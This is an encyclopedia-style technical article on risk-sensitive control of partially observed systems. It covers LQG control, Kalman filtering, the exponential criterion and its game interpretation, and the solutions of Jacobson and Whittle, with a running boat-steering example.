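# Risk-Sensitive Control of Partially Observed Systems

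## Controlling a system whose state is hidden

Risk-sensitive control of partially observed systems is a branch of stochastic control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems subject to random disturbances. A system is partially observed when the controller cannot see its state directly and must rely on noisy measurements and the record of its own past actions. Control is risk-sensitive when the controller minimises a quantity other than average cost, one that gives rare large losses more weight than the average does (or less, for a risk-seeking controller). Control theorists worked out the linear case in the 1970s and 1980s and a nonlinear theory in the 1990s. Nearly every result in both modifies the older solution of the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the controller minimises average cost.

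### The model

The standard linear model, as in Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, runs in steps $k = 0, 1, \dots, N$:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = H x_k + v_k.$$

The vector $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ is the control and $y_k$ is the measurement. The process noise $w_k$ disturbs the state, while the measurement noise $v_k$ affects only the measurement. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, independent from step to step, and independent of each other and of the initial state, which is also Gaussian. The controller's designer knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $H$ and the noise covariances $W$ and $V$. These are strong assumptions, so it is useful to note where each one is used.

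A boat that has to hold the centreline of a straight channel is a simple example. The state is the boat's sideways offset in metres, and the control is a sideways correction. Currents supply the process noise, and a satellite receiver reports the offset with an error. Then $A = B = H = 1$. We set the variance of both noises to 1, so the current shifts the boat by about a metre per step and the receiver errs by about a metre. A more realistic state would include the sideways speed, which the controller has to infer from successive positions because no instrument on board measures it. The formulas stay the same, with matrices in place of numbers.

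A policy is a rule that chooses the control $u_k$ from the data available at step $k$, which are the readings $y_0, \dots, y_k$ and the earlier controls $u_0, \dots, u_{k-1}$. The data grow with every step, so at step 100 the rule takes 101 readings and 100 controls as input. The problem as stated does not guarantee that a shorter summary of the data is enough.

The total cost is quadratic:

$$C = \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left( x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k \right) + \tfrac12 x_N^\top Q_N x_N.$$

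$Q$ and $Q_N$ weight the penalty for being off target, and $R$, which must be positive definite, weights the penalty for effort. Many texts omit the factor ½, which doubles the cost but doesn't change the optimal control. The LQG problem is to find the policy that minimizes the expected cost $E[C]$. The boat example uses $Q = Q_N = R = 1$.

### The solution for average cost

Suppose for a moment that the controller sees $x_k$ exactly. Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards from the last step. The cost-to-go, which is the least expected cost from step $k$ onwards, turns out to be $\tfrac12 x_k^\top P_k x_k$ plus a constant, where $P_N = Q_N$ and

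$$P_k = Q + A^\top P_{k+1} A - A^\top P_{k+1} B (R + B^\top P_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{k+1} A.$$

This recursion is the Riccati equation. The optimal control is linear in the state, $u_k = K_k x_k$, with gain $K_k = -(R + B^\top P_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{k+1} A$. For the boat, $P$ takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615 going back from the end of the voyage, and settles at 1.618. Far from the end, the best correction is therefore 62% of the current offset.

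The covariance $W$ does not appear in these formulas. The next state is $Ax + Bu + w$. Averaging its quadratic cost over $w$ removes the terms linear in $w$, because $w$ has mean zero, and turns the quadratic term into the constant $\tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(P_{k+1} W)$. This constant raises the average cost but does not depend on $u$, so the controller that minimises average cost is the same however large the noise is.

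The controller does not see $x_k$, of course. What it can have is the probability distribution of $x_k$ given the data, and in the linear Gaussian model that distribution is itself Gaussian, with some mean $\hat x_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The Kalman filter computes the two recursively. It first predicts, using the model and the known control:

$$\hat x_{k+1}^- = A \hat x_k + B u_k, \qquad \Sigma_{k+1}^- = A \Sigma_k A^\top + W.$$

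Then the new reading arrives, and the filter corrects the prediction in proportion to the surprise:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = \hat x_{k+1}^- + L_{k+1} (y_{k+1} - H \hat x_{k+1}^-), \qquad \Sigma_{k+1} = (I - L_{k+1} H)\, \Sigma_{k+1}^-,$$

with gain $L_{k+1} = \Sigma_{k+1}^- H^\top (H \Sigma_{k+1}^- H^\top + V)^{-1}$. Large uncertainty in the prediction raises the gain and large sensor noise lowers it. Both formulas come from a standard fact about jointly Gaussian vectors: given one of them, the mean of the other is a linear function (plus a constant) of the observed value, and its covariance does not depend on the observed value at all. One can therefore compute every $\Sigma_k$ and $L_k$ before the voyage starts.

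If the boat's initial offset has variance 1, the predicted variances start at 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and converge to 1.618. These are the same numbers as in the control problem, but running forwards in time, because the predicted covariance obeys its own Riccati equation, with $W$ in place of $Q$ and $V$ in place of $R$. In the steady state, the filter moves its estimate 62% of the way from the prediction to the reading, and the error variance is 0.62, compared with 1 for a raw reading.

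The optimal policy when the state is hidden is then $u_k = K_k \hat x_k$, where $K_k$ is the gain from the fully observed problem and $\hat x_k$ is the Kalman estimate.

### Why estimation and control come apart

That answer looks obvious, and it shouldn't. As Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out, $\hat x_k$ is the estimate with the smallest mean-square error, and this alone does not prove that plugging it into the control law gives the smallest cost. The proof takes two steps. Completing the square in the dynamic programming recursion gives, for any policy whatever,

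$$E[C] = \text{const} + \tfrac12 \sum_k E\left[ (u_k - K_k x_k)^\top M_k (u_k - K_k x_k) \right], \qquad M_k = R + B^\top P_{k+1} B.$$

The state is $x_k = \hat x_k + e_k$, where $e_k$ is the estimation error. Given the data, $e_k$ has mean zero, so the cross terms vanish and each summand splits into $(u_k - K_k \hat x_k)^\top M_k (u_k - K_k \hat x_k)$ and a remainder $\mathrm{tr}(K_k^\top M_k K_k \Sigma_k)$. Setting $u_k = K_k \hat x_k$ makes the first part zero. This choice is optimal if the remainder does not depend on the controls.

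The conclusion depends on that condition, which holds in the linear model because the controls cannot change $\Sigma_k$. If they could, a policy might accept worse control now to estimate the state better later. *Linear Quadratic Problems*, a set of lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, proves that they can't, using an argument from Bertsekas's textbook on dynamic programming. The proof compares two copies of the system with the same noises, one under some policy and the other with all controls zero. The controls add to the first copy's state a term that the controller can compute exactly, since it chose them. Subtracting that term's effect from the readings gives exactly the readings of the uncontrolled copy. The two sets of data therefore carry the same information about the random part of the state, so the error $e_k$ is the same in both copies, whatever the policy.

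By the same argument, the optimal control is still $K_k$ times the conditional mean of the state for any independent zero-mean noises of finite variance, Gaussian or not. When the noises are Gaussian, the Kalman filter computes this mean efficiently by recursion. Under other noises, the conditional mean is generally not linear in the data, so the Kalman filter does not compute it.

For the boat, the average cost per step is 0.81 if the helmsman sees the true offset and 1.12 with the noisy receiver, so not seeing the offset adds 0.31. The example also shows that the filter and control designs are independent. Increasing the variance of the current tenfold raises the filter gain from 0.62 to 0.92 and leaves the control gain at −0.62. Increasing the weight on the offset in the cost tenfold instead changes the control gain to −0.92 and leaves the filter gain at 0.62.

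A control has a dual effect when it changes what the controller will later know as well as where the system goes. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, give an example with linear scalar dynamics and a sensor that gives no reading at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. A nonzero control before a sign reading shifts the state relative to zero and makes the reading less informative. In their three-step version, the best control at that point is zero, both for steering the state and for learning about it, so the rule of treating the conditional mean as the true state remains optimal despite the dual effect. The example refutes half of a 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, the claim that this rule is optimal only if there is no dual effect. The other half, that the rule is optimal whenever there is no dual effect, still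 holds.

### Two terms with several meanings

"Certainty equivalence" entered control theory from economics, where Herbert Simon and Henri Theil used the idea in 1956 and 1957. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's strict definition, it means that the optimal policy is the feedback rule of the noise-free, fully observed problem, applied to the conditional mean of the state. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, by van de Water and Willems, instead defines it in terms of the conditional expectation of the control that would be optimal with no uncertainty. The two definitions give the same control in the LQG problem.

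Experts have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about whether separation holds when the cost is an exponential. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974), in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, concluded that separation holds but certainty equivalence does not. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, found that modified versions of both hold. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems with an Exponential-of-Integral Performance Index*, solved the continuous-time counterpart of Whittle's problem and reported that separation fails in general. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, and *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986), from Whittle's side of the literature, partly addresses what the two terms should mean in this setting.

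Here, certainty equivalence means that the best control is the full-information control applied to a single estimate of the state. The estimate need not be the conditional mean, and the full-information control may depend on the noise. Separation means that one can design the estimator and the controller independently, each without the other's data. Both hold in LQG, where $K_k$ depends only on $A$, $B$ and the cost weights, and $L_k$ depends only on $A$, $H$, the noise covariances and the initial uncertainty.

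Many authors also call a policy "separated" when the control depends on the data only through some statistic. This is a much weaker property, because the statistic may depend on the cost. *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (James, Baras and Elliott, 1994) uses the word this way. Its statistic is the information state, a function on the state space that is updated with each reading and contains all the past information needed for optimal control.

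### When large costs weigh more

A policy that always costs 10 has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing nine times in ten and 100 the tenth time. A boat owner may still prefer the first if a cost of 100 means running aground. Bensoussan and van Schuppen gave this kind of reason for preferring an exponential of the cost, which treats small and large deviations from the target differently. The theory uses it in the form $\tfrac1\mu \log E \exp(\mu C)$, where $C$ is the cost and the risk parameter $\mu$ is positive for a risk-averse controller.

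Lee lists risk-sensitive objectives among the things that can introduce a dual effect and so couple estimation with control. For a linear system the coupling must have some other source, because the argument with the two copies does not depend on the cost, and the estimation error is still independent of the control. When the objective is the expected cost, process noise and estimation error each add a constant, so the controller can ignore both. When the objective is the expected exponential of the cost, their contributions multiply with everything else. It is therefore open whether the gain can still ignore the noise, as it does in LQG, and whether one estimate of the state is still enough. If one is enough, it may no longer be the conditional mean, and the filter that computes it may need to depend on the cost function.

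Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the linear problem with a fully observed state. He found a linear controller whose gain depends on the process noise, and related it to a deterministic game. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson added noisy measurements a year later, and by 1981 there were finite-dimensional controllers for special cases, such as a cost on the final state alone or a system without process noise. Whittle solved the general linear problem in discrete time in 1981. Bensoussan and van Schuppen solved it in continuous time in a 1983 report, which became a journal article in 1985. They wrote that people had long thought the general case had no finite-dimensional optimal controller. Whittle (1991), in *A risk-sensitive maximum principle*, moved to nonlinear systems with imperfect observation and gave an approximate solution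 for small noise, using arguments he called heuristic. James, Baras and Elliott then developed a theory based on the information state. They used formal calculation for continuous time in *Output Feedback Risk-Sensitive Control and Differential Games for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (1993), and gave proofs for discrete time in their 1994 paper. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, extended the theory to systems with finitely many states.

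## The exponential criterion, and its solution when the state is seen

The exponential criterion, written $\rho_\mu$, is

$$\rho_\mu(C) = \frac1\mu \log E \exp(\mu C).$$

The criterion $\rho_\mu(C)$ has the units of a cost. A controller that minimises it is indifferent between the random cost $C$ and a sure cost of $\rho_\mu(C)$, which is why economists call it a certainty equivalent. The control rule called certainty equivalence is different. In finance and machine learning, the criterion is usually called the entropic risk measure. As $\mu$ goes to zero, it tends to $E[C]$, so LQG is the limiting case of everything below.

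### Mean, variance and the later terms

Expanding the logarithm in powers of $\mu$ gives

$$\rho_\mu(C) = \kappa_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\kappa_2 + \frac{\mu^2}{6}\kappa_3 + \frac{\mu^3}{24}\kappa_4 + \dots$$

The $\kappa_n$ are the cumulants of $C$. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is positive when the distribution has a long tail of large costs. For small $\mu$ the criterion is therefore roughly the mean plus $\mu/2$ times the variance, so it penalises spread when $\mu$ is positive and rewards it when $\mu$ is negative.

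The approximation fails fairly quickly. Let $x$ be Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and let $C = x^2/2$. The expected cost is 1 and the variance of the cost is 1.5, so for $\mu = 0.5$ the first two terms give 1.375. A Gaussian integral gives the exact value,

$$\rho_\mu(C) = \frac{1}{2(1-\mu)} - \frac{\log(1-\mu)}{2\mu},$$

which is about 1.69. The third and fourth terms contribute 0.17 and 0.08, and the rest of the series makes up the difference. At $\mu = 0.9$ the exact value is 6.28, while the two-term version gives 1.68. From $\mu = 1$ onwards the criterion is infinite, because $\exp(\mu x^2/2)$ then grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls. With a cost that grew like $x^4$, every positive $\mu$ would give infinity.

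Whether the variance term changes the decision depends on the noise. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, consider a one-step problem with cost $u^2 + (w+u)^2$, where $w$ has mean zero and variance 1. The mean cost is $1 + 2u^2$, so a controller that minimises the mean chooses $u = 0$ whatever the distribution of $w$. The variance of the cost is $4u^2 + 4u\,E[w^3]$ plus a constant. Their noise has skewness −0.5, so a small positive $u$ lowers the variance, and a controller that weighs both mean and variance picks some $u$ between 0 and 0.25. With Gaussian noise, $E[w^3]$ is zero, so $u = 0$ minimises both the mean and the variance.

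The sign and scale of the parameter differ between papers, so anyone comparing results has to check both. Smith and Chapman write the exponent as $-\theta C/2$, so their $\theta$ is $-2\mu$ and a risk-averse controller has a negative $\theta$. Authors who maximise a reward also have a negative parameter for risk aversion, since a reward is minus a cost. Some papers leave out the factor ½ in the quadratic cost, which halves the parameter that produces the same behaviour.

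### A worst case with a price

For positive $\mu$ the criterion has a second form. Let $P$ be the probability law that the model assigns to the noise, and let $\tilde P$ be any other law. The relative entropy $D(\tilde P \| P)$ is the average, under $\tilde P$, of the log-likelihood ratio between the two, and it is zero only when they agree. Then

$$\rho_\mu(C) = \sup_{\tilde P} \left\{ \tilde E[C] - \frac1\mu D(\tilde P \| P) \right\}.$$

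The proof takes one line once the right law is at hand. Multiply the likelihood of every outcome by $e^{\mu C}$ and renormalise, and call the result $P^*$. Substituting its density into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $\tilde P$,

$$\tilde E[C] - \frac1\mu D(\tilde P \| P) = \rho_\mu(C) - \frac1\mu D(\tilde P \| P^*).$$

The last term is never negative, so the left side is at most $\rho_\mu(C)$, and it reaches that value at $\tilde P = P^*$. One can picture an opponent who picks the law of the noise to make the cost high and is penalized for every departure from the model. A larger $\mu$ reduces the penalty. For negative $\mu$, the same identity gives an infimum instead of a supremum, and the risk-seeking controller plans for a noise law that makes the cost low, again with a penalty for departing from the model.

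In the example with $\mu = 0.5$, the law $P^*$ makes $x$ Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2. The expected cost under $P^*$ is 3 and the relative entropy is 0.653, so the opponent's penalty is 1.307. Subtracting this penalty from the expected cost gives 1.693, the value found above.

Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, use this duality to turn the exponential problem into a game with an ordinary expected cost. Their opponent may only shift the mean of the Gaussian noise. Shifting noise with covariance $W$ by $\gamma$ has relative entropy $\tfrac12 \gamma^\top W^{-1}\gamma$, so the penalty is quadratic in $\gamma$. In the example, the best pure shift yields 1.5, and widening the distribution as well raises this to 1.69. In linear problems with quadratic cost, the widening adds only a constant, so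 omitting it does not change the optimal control.

This differs from classical worst-case design, in which the designer fixes a bounded set of possible disturbances and plans for the most harmful one (Wang and Chapman, 2021, *Risk-averse autonomous systems*). Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no such set exists, and the entropy penalty takes its place. The penalty can also represent errors in the model, but that use needs a separate argument about how large the errors may be.

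### Why an exponential and not another curve

Other increasing convex functions of cost would also express risk aversion. The exponential has a computational advantage that comes from the rule $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Suppose the controller sees the state and has already paid $a$. The criterion for the whole run is then $a$ plus the criterion for the remaining cost. The amount already paid drops out of the comparison between controls, and dynamic programming works on the original state:

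$$V_k(x) = \min_u \left\{ c(x,u) + \frac1\mu \log E \exp\left(\mu V_{k+1}(x')\right) \right\},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $x'$ is the next state.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, developed the first theory of this kind, for systems whose state moves at random among finitely many values. They assumed the "delta property", which means that adding the same amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by that amount. If $\varphi$ is the curve applied to cost, a random cost with mean $a$ and small variance $s^2$ has a certainty equivalent about $\tfrac12 s^2 \varphi''(a)/\varphi'(a)$ above its mean. The delta property requires this premium to be the same at every $a$, so $\varphi''/\varphi'$ must be constant, and $\varphi$ must be a straight line or an exponential.

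Someone who wants to minimise the probability that the total cost exceeds 10 should avoid any control that could add more than 1 once the total reaches 9, but can take larger risks when the total is only 2. Their best control therefore depends on the running total as well as on the state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, handle general curves by extending the state space. Smith and Chapman describe the same method for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The controller keeps an extra variable that records the cost so far. The range of that variable grows with the largest possible total, which limits the size of problem a computer can handle.

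Whittle (1994) argued that the exponential is a natural choice in its own right, and that risk-sensitive versions of certainty equivalence hold outside the linear-quadratic-Gaussian setting.

Much of the advantage disappears when the state is hidden. The past cost depends on past states, so the controller does not know it. The factor $e^{\mu a}$ is then random and correlated with the current state, so the controller can no longer pull it out of the expectation.

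Suppose the readings leave two equally likely histories for the boat. In the first, it is left of the centreline and the voyage has cost 4 so far. In the second, it is right of the centreline and the voyage has cost nothing. With $\mu = 0.5$, the exponential weights the first history by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the second by 1, so the best control is the one that would be best if the boat were on the left with probability 0.88. This is reasonable because the total is already high in the first history, so a further loss does more harm there. Because past cost affects the best control, the conditional distribution of the state, which was all that LQG needed, is no longer sufficient. The controller has to keep a version of it in which each possible history is also weighted by the exponential of $\mu$ times its past cost.

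### Objections

The exponential criterion's computational convenience is no evidence that anyone's preferences are exponential. Smith and Chapman point out that the mean-variance interpretation holds only for small $\mu$. Outside that range, the criterion combines infinitely many moments, and a designer has little basis for choosing $\mu$. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that practitioners usually prefer quantiles, CVaR or the probability of crossing a threshold.

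Their reply is to use the exponential criterion as a tool for those other measures. For a threshold $T$, Chernoff's bound gives

$$\Pr(C \ge T) \le \exp\left(-\mu\,(T - \rho_\mu(C))\right) \quad \text{for every } \mu > 0,$$

so a designer can solve the problem for many values of $\mu$ and keep the policy with the best bound. In a system with finitely many states and controls and a finite horizon, Marthe and colleagues proved that finitely many policies cover all values of $\mu$, and they gave an algorithm that finds them. This is a good answer to the worry about picking $\mu$, but the bound itself can be loose. In the example above with $T = 5$, the best $\mu$ is about 0.63 and the bound is 0.17, while the true probability is 0.015. In the linear Gaussian problem the optimal gain varies continuously with $\mu$, so there is no finite list of policies, though scanning $\mu$ is cheap because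 each value needs only one matrix recursion.

A related complaint is that the entropic measure is not coherent. Coherence is a set of axioms from finance, one of which requires that doubling every cost doubles the risk. The entropic measure instead satisfies $\rho_\mu(2C) = 2\rho_{2\mu}(C)$. In the example, $\rho_{0.5}(C)$ is 1.69 and $\rho_{0.5}(2C)$ is infinite. Part of this is a matter of units, since $\mu$ is measured in one over the unit of cost and has to be rescaled when the currency changes. The rest is a claim that doubling the stakes of a bet makes it more than twice as bad. That seems defensible for a boat that can run aground, and less so for a large fund that can split its bets.

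The mean of $e^{\mu C}$ is also hard to estimate by simulation. At $\mu = 0.5$ in the example, $e^{\mu C}$ has infinite variance, so an average over simulated runs converges slowly and depends on a few extreme ones. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound for planning by sampling that has a factor $e^{2\mu R}$ when costs lie between $-R$ and $R$.

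### Discounting

The objection with the largest literature concerns discounting, where a cost $k$ steps ahead counts with weight $\delta^k$ for some $\delta < 1$. If the discounted total goes into the exponential, every cost remaining at step $k$ carries the factor $\delta^k$, so the controller behaves like one that starts afresh with the risk parameter $\mu\delta^k$. The recursion that Santos and colleagues use has this shrinking parameter. With $\delta = 0.95$, the parameter halves after about 14 steps.

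*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) had already shown that optimal policies under exponential utility with time preference need not be stationary, even over an infinite horizon. *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting* (Hopkins, 1994) found the same for linear systems with constant coefficients. In *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014), the effect of the risk parameter wears off over time, until the decision rule is the ordinary linear-quadratic one. These preferences are consistent, but it is strange that they make the boat owner careful this year and indifferent to risk in twenty years.

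Hansen and Sargent's remedy, from the mid-1990s, is to define the criterion by a recursion instead of by a total:

$$V_k = c_k + \frac{\delta}{\mu} \log E_k \exp(\mu V_{k+1}),$$

where $E_k$ is the expectation given what the controller knows at step $k$. The risk parameter now stays the same at every step, and the optimal rule can be stationary. In exchange, $V_0$ no longer depends only on the probability distribution of the discounted total. Take a cost that falls at step 2 and has the distribution of $x^2/2$ above, with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Seen from step 0, it is worth 1.37 if chance settles it at step 2 and 1.27 if chance settles it a step earlier, although the payment is the same. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the user minds late news.

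Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, moves the discount factor inside the exponential, so the second term becomes $\tfrac1\mu \log E_k \exp(\delta\mu V_{k+1})$. With a fully observed state, this is Hansen and Sargent's criterion with $\delta\mu$ in place of $\mu$. The change matters when the state is hidden, because the current cost $c_k$ is then uncertain too, and Vitale can put it under the same expectation by minimising $E_k \exp(\mu(c_k + \delta V_{k+1}))$.

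His criterion leaves out the costs of earlier steps, however, so it does not reduce to Whittle's problem even at $\delta = 1$. The reweighting of histories disappears, and the controller runs the ordinary Kalman filter and then corrects its estimate $\hat x$ to $(I - \mu\Sigma\Pi)^{-1}\hat x$, where $\Sigma$ is the error covariance and $\Pi$ measures future cost. The proof also treats the next step's criterion as a function of the next state, which the controller still won't see, so the hidden-state result is less secure than the fully observed one.

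According to the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, Whittle thought in 2002 that the solution depends on how one interprets discounting. For example, if $\delta$ is the probability that the process continues for another step, the costs need no weights. The recursion becomes $V_k = c_k + \tfrac1\mu \log(1 - \delta + \delta E_k \exp(\mu V_{k+1}))$, with a constant risk parameter. But its solution is not quadratic in the state, so the optimal control is no longer linear. The rest of the theory treats problems with a finite horizon and no discounting.

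### Jacobson's solution

Jacobson changed LQG in two ways: the controller sees the state, and the exponential criterion replaces the average. Vitale's proof, with the discount factor set to one, is a short way to the answer. Suppose the criterion from step $k+1$ onwards is $\tfrac12 x^\top \Pi_{k+1} x$ plus a constant. Write $z = Ax_k + Bu_k$ for the next state without its noise. Averaging over the noise first gives

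$$\frac1\mu \log E \exp\left(\tfrac{\mu}{2}(z+w)^\top \Pi_{k+1} (z+w)\right) = \tfrac12 z^\top \tilde\Pi_{k+1} z + \text{const}, \qquad \tilde\Pi_{k+1} = (\Pi_{k+1}^{-1} - \mu W)^{-1}.$$

This step needs Gaussian noise. Under another law the left side is generally not quadratic in $z$, and the recursion does not close. What remains is the LQG minimisation over $u$ with $\tilde\Pi_{k+1}$ in place of $P_{k+1}$. The optimal control is therefore linear,

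$$u_k = -(R + B^\top \tilde\Pi_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^\top \tilde\Pi_{k+1} A\, x_k,$$

and the matrix obeys

$$\Pi_k = Q + A^\top \left(\Pi_{k+1}^{-1} + B R^{-1} B^\top - \mu W\right)^{-1} A, \qquad \Pi_N = Q_N.$$

At $\mu = 0$ this is the LQG Riccati equation in a different algebraic form. (If $\Pi_{k+1}$ has no inverse, $\tilde\Pi_{k+1} = \Pi_{k+1}(I - \mu W \Pi_{k+1})^{-1}$ gives the same result.)

The only new term is $-\mu W$, which makes the gain depend on the noise level. The noise adds only a constant to the average cost, but its effect on the spread of the cost depends on the state. For a scalar state, the variance of $\tfrac12\Pi(z+w)^2$ contains the term $\Pi^2 W z^2$, which grows with the distance from the target. Risk aversion therefore adds a reason to keep the state close to the target, and this reason is stronger when the noise is larger.

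For the boat, where all the matrices equal 1, the gain settles far from the end of the voyage at these values:

| $\mu$ | Correction per metre of offset | Variance of the offset | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

The cautious helmsman corrects harder than the LQG gain prescribes. At $\mu = 0.2$ this raises the average cost by only 2% and lowers the exponential criterion, per step of a long voyage, from 1.11 to 1.06. Vitale found the same tendency in a model of a central bank that sets interest rates. The risk-averse bank reacts more strongly to inflation, which makes inflation vary less and leaves the variances of the interest rate and of output unchanged.

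The gain now depends on the noise level as well. With $\mu = 0.04$, the helmsman corrects 64% of the offset when the current's variance is 1 and 88% when it is 10, whereas the LQG gain is 62% in both cases. Jacobson concluded that certainty equivalence, in its strict sense, fails. The designer must therefore know $W$ to compute the gain, whereas an LQG designer who sees the state need not.

The solution exists only while $\Pi_{k+1}^{-1} - \mu W$ is positive definite at every step. If this condition fails, the next disturbance alone makes the expected exponential infinite, whatever the control. For the boat, a solution exists for voyages of every length when $\mu$ is at most 0.5. At $\mu = 0.6$, a one-step voyage has a solution but a two-step voyage does not. Vitale interprets this as an agent so pessimistic that it regards its own control as useless. Hiding the state can only make this breakdown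 of the criterion happen sooner.

### The noise as an opponent

The dual form explains the shape of Jacobson's recursion. In it, an opponent replaces the random noise and chooses $w_k$, after seeing the control, to maximise the cost minus a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2\mu} w_k^\top W^{-1} w_k$. The best choice is $w_k = \mu W \tilde\Pi_{k+1} z$, which gives the value $\tfrac12 z^\top\tilde\Pi_{k+1}z$. Averaging the exponential over the Gaussian noise gives the same value up to a constant, and so the same controller.

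In the recursion, $BR^{-1}B^\top$ measures how easily the controller can push the state in each direction, and $\mu W$ measures the same for the opponent. The two terms have opposite signs because the controller and the opponent push against each other. At $\mu = 0.2$ the helmsman steers as if, for each metre of offset, a current will push the boat about 0.14 metres further out on the next step. The boat actually drifts at random, and the imagined current is only a device for computing the gain.

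Jacobson found two games of this kind, a noncooperative one for positive $\mu$ and a cooperative one for negative $\mu$. In the cooperative game, the second player shares the controller's aim but is still penalized for each move, and the controller relies on that player for part of the control. This is why the boat's gain is only 0.37 at $\mu = -1$.

*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) builds on the same balance between control and noise. It considers nonlinear systems $dx = f\,dt + g u\,dt + h\,dw$ with a cost on the state and a quadratic cost on the control. The target is the law of the uncontrolled system's paths, with the likelihood of each path multiplied by $\exp(-\text{state cost}/\lambda)$ for a constant $\lambda > 0$, so that paths with low state cost become more likely. The controller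 tries to bring the law of the controlled system close to this target, as measured by the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, which tends to relative entropy as $\alpha \to 1$. The paper proves that this is the exponential control problem with $\mu = (\alpha - 1)/\lambda$, up to a rescaling of the control by the factor $\alpha$. Orders above 1 correspond to risk aversion and orders below 1 to risk seeking.

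The conditions are restrictive. Control and noise must act on the state through the same directions, and the control weight must satisfy

$$R = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\, g^\top (h h^\top)^{+} g,$$

where the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. For a boat with one control and one noise this merely fixes $\lambda$. With several controls it dictates the relative price of each, which in LQG is the designer's free choice.

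In the notation above, the condition is $BR^{-1}B^\top - \mu W = W/\lambda$, so no push in any direction is penalised less for the opponent than for the control. The same difference is the coefficient in the continuous-time version of Jacobson's Riccati equation. *Generalised risk-sensitive control with full and partial state observation* gives a sufficient condition for a solution, which is that this difference is positive and the state weight is nonnegative. The equivalence therefore covers a favourable class of problems, which excludes those where noise acts in directions the control cannot.

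Kataoka and colleagues also require that the exponential of any multiple of the total control effort have a finite average along uncontrolled paths. Bounded controls satisfy this, but Jacobson's linear feedback does not. In continuous time the uncontrolled boat follows a Brownian motion, and the average of $\exp(c\int_0^T x^2\,dt)$ is infinite once $c$ reaches $\pi^2/(8T^2)$. The theorem as stated therefore excludes linear feedback. The result probably extends to it, because the proof uses the condition only to justify two changes of probability law, which one can check directly in the linear case. The theorem also assumes that the controller observes the state exactly.

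## Whittle's solution for linear systems with noisy measurements

Jacobson's controller needs the exact state. Whittle removed that requirement in 1981, for the same linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. His controller has the recursive filter and feedback gain of the LQG controller, plus one matrix that joins them. He turned every expectation into a maximisation, leaving a single quadratic function whose stationary point gives the control. *iRiSC* (Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti, 2021) sets out his argument in a few pages, with the opposite sign for the risk parameter.

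### Stress

The random quantities in the problem are the initial state and the two noises. Before the first reading, let $x_0$ be Gaussian with mean $m_0^-$ and covariance $\Omega_0^-$. The joint density of all the random quantities is then proportional to $e^{-D}$, where

$$D = \tfrac12 (x_0 - m_0^-)^\top (\Omega_0^-)^{-1} (x_0 - m_0^-) + \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left( w_k^\top W^{-1} w_k + v_k^\top V^{-1} v_k \right).$$

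A large $D$ means an improbable outcome. The average of $e^{\mu C}$ is the integral of $e^{\mu C - D}$, up to a constant that the controls do not affect. Whittle wrote the exponent as $\mu$ times

$$\mathcal S = C - \frac1\mu D$$

and called $\mathcal S$ the stress. For positive $\mu$ it is the cost minus a charge for improbability, the same balance as in the game against the noise. The opponent in that game now also chooses the initial state and the errors of the sensor. The readings already taken restrict this choice, because $v_k$ has to equal $y_k - Hx_k$.

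### Replacing an integral by a maximum

The whole derivation rests on one fact about Gaussian integrals. Let $q(z,a)$ be a quadratic function of two vectors, strictly concave in $z$, with second derivative $-G$ in $z$. Let $\hat z$ be the maximising $z$ for a given $a$. Completing the square gives

$$q(z,a) = q(\hat z,a) - \tfrac12 (z-\hat z)^\top G (z - \hat z), \qquad \int e^{q(z,a)}\,dz = (2\pi)^{n/2} |G|^{-1/2} \, e^{\max_z q(z,a)},$$

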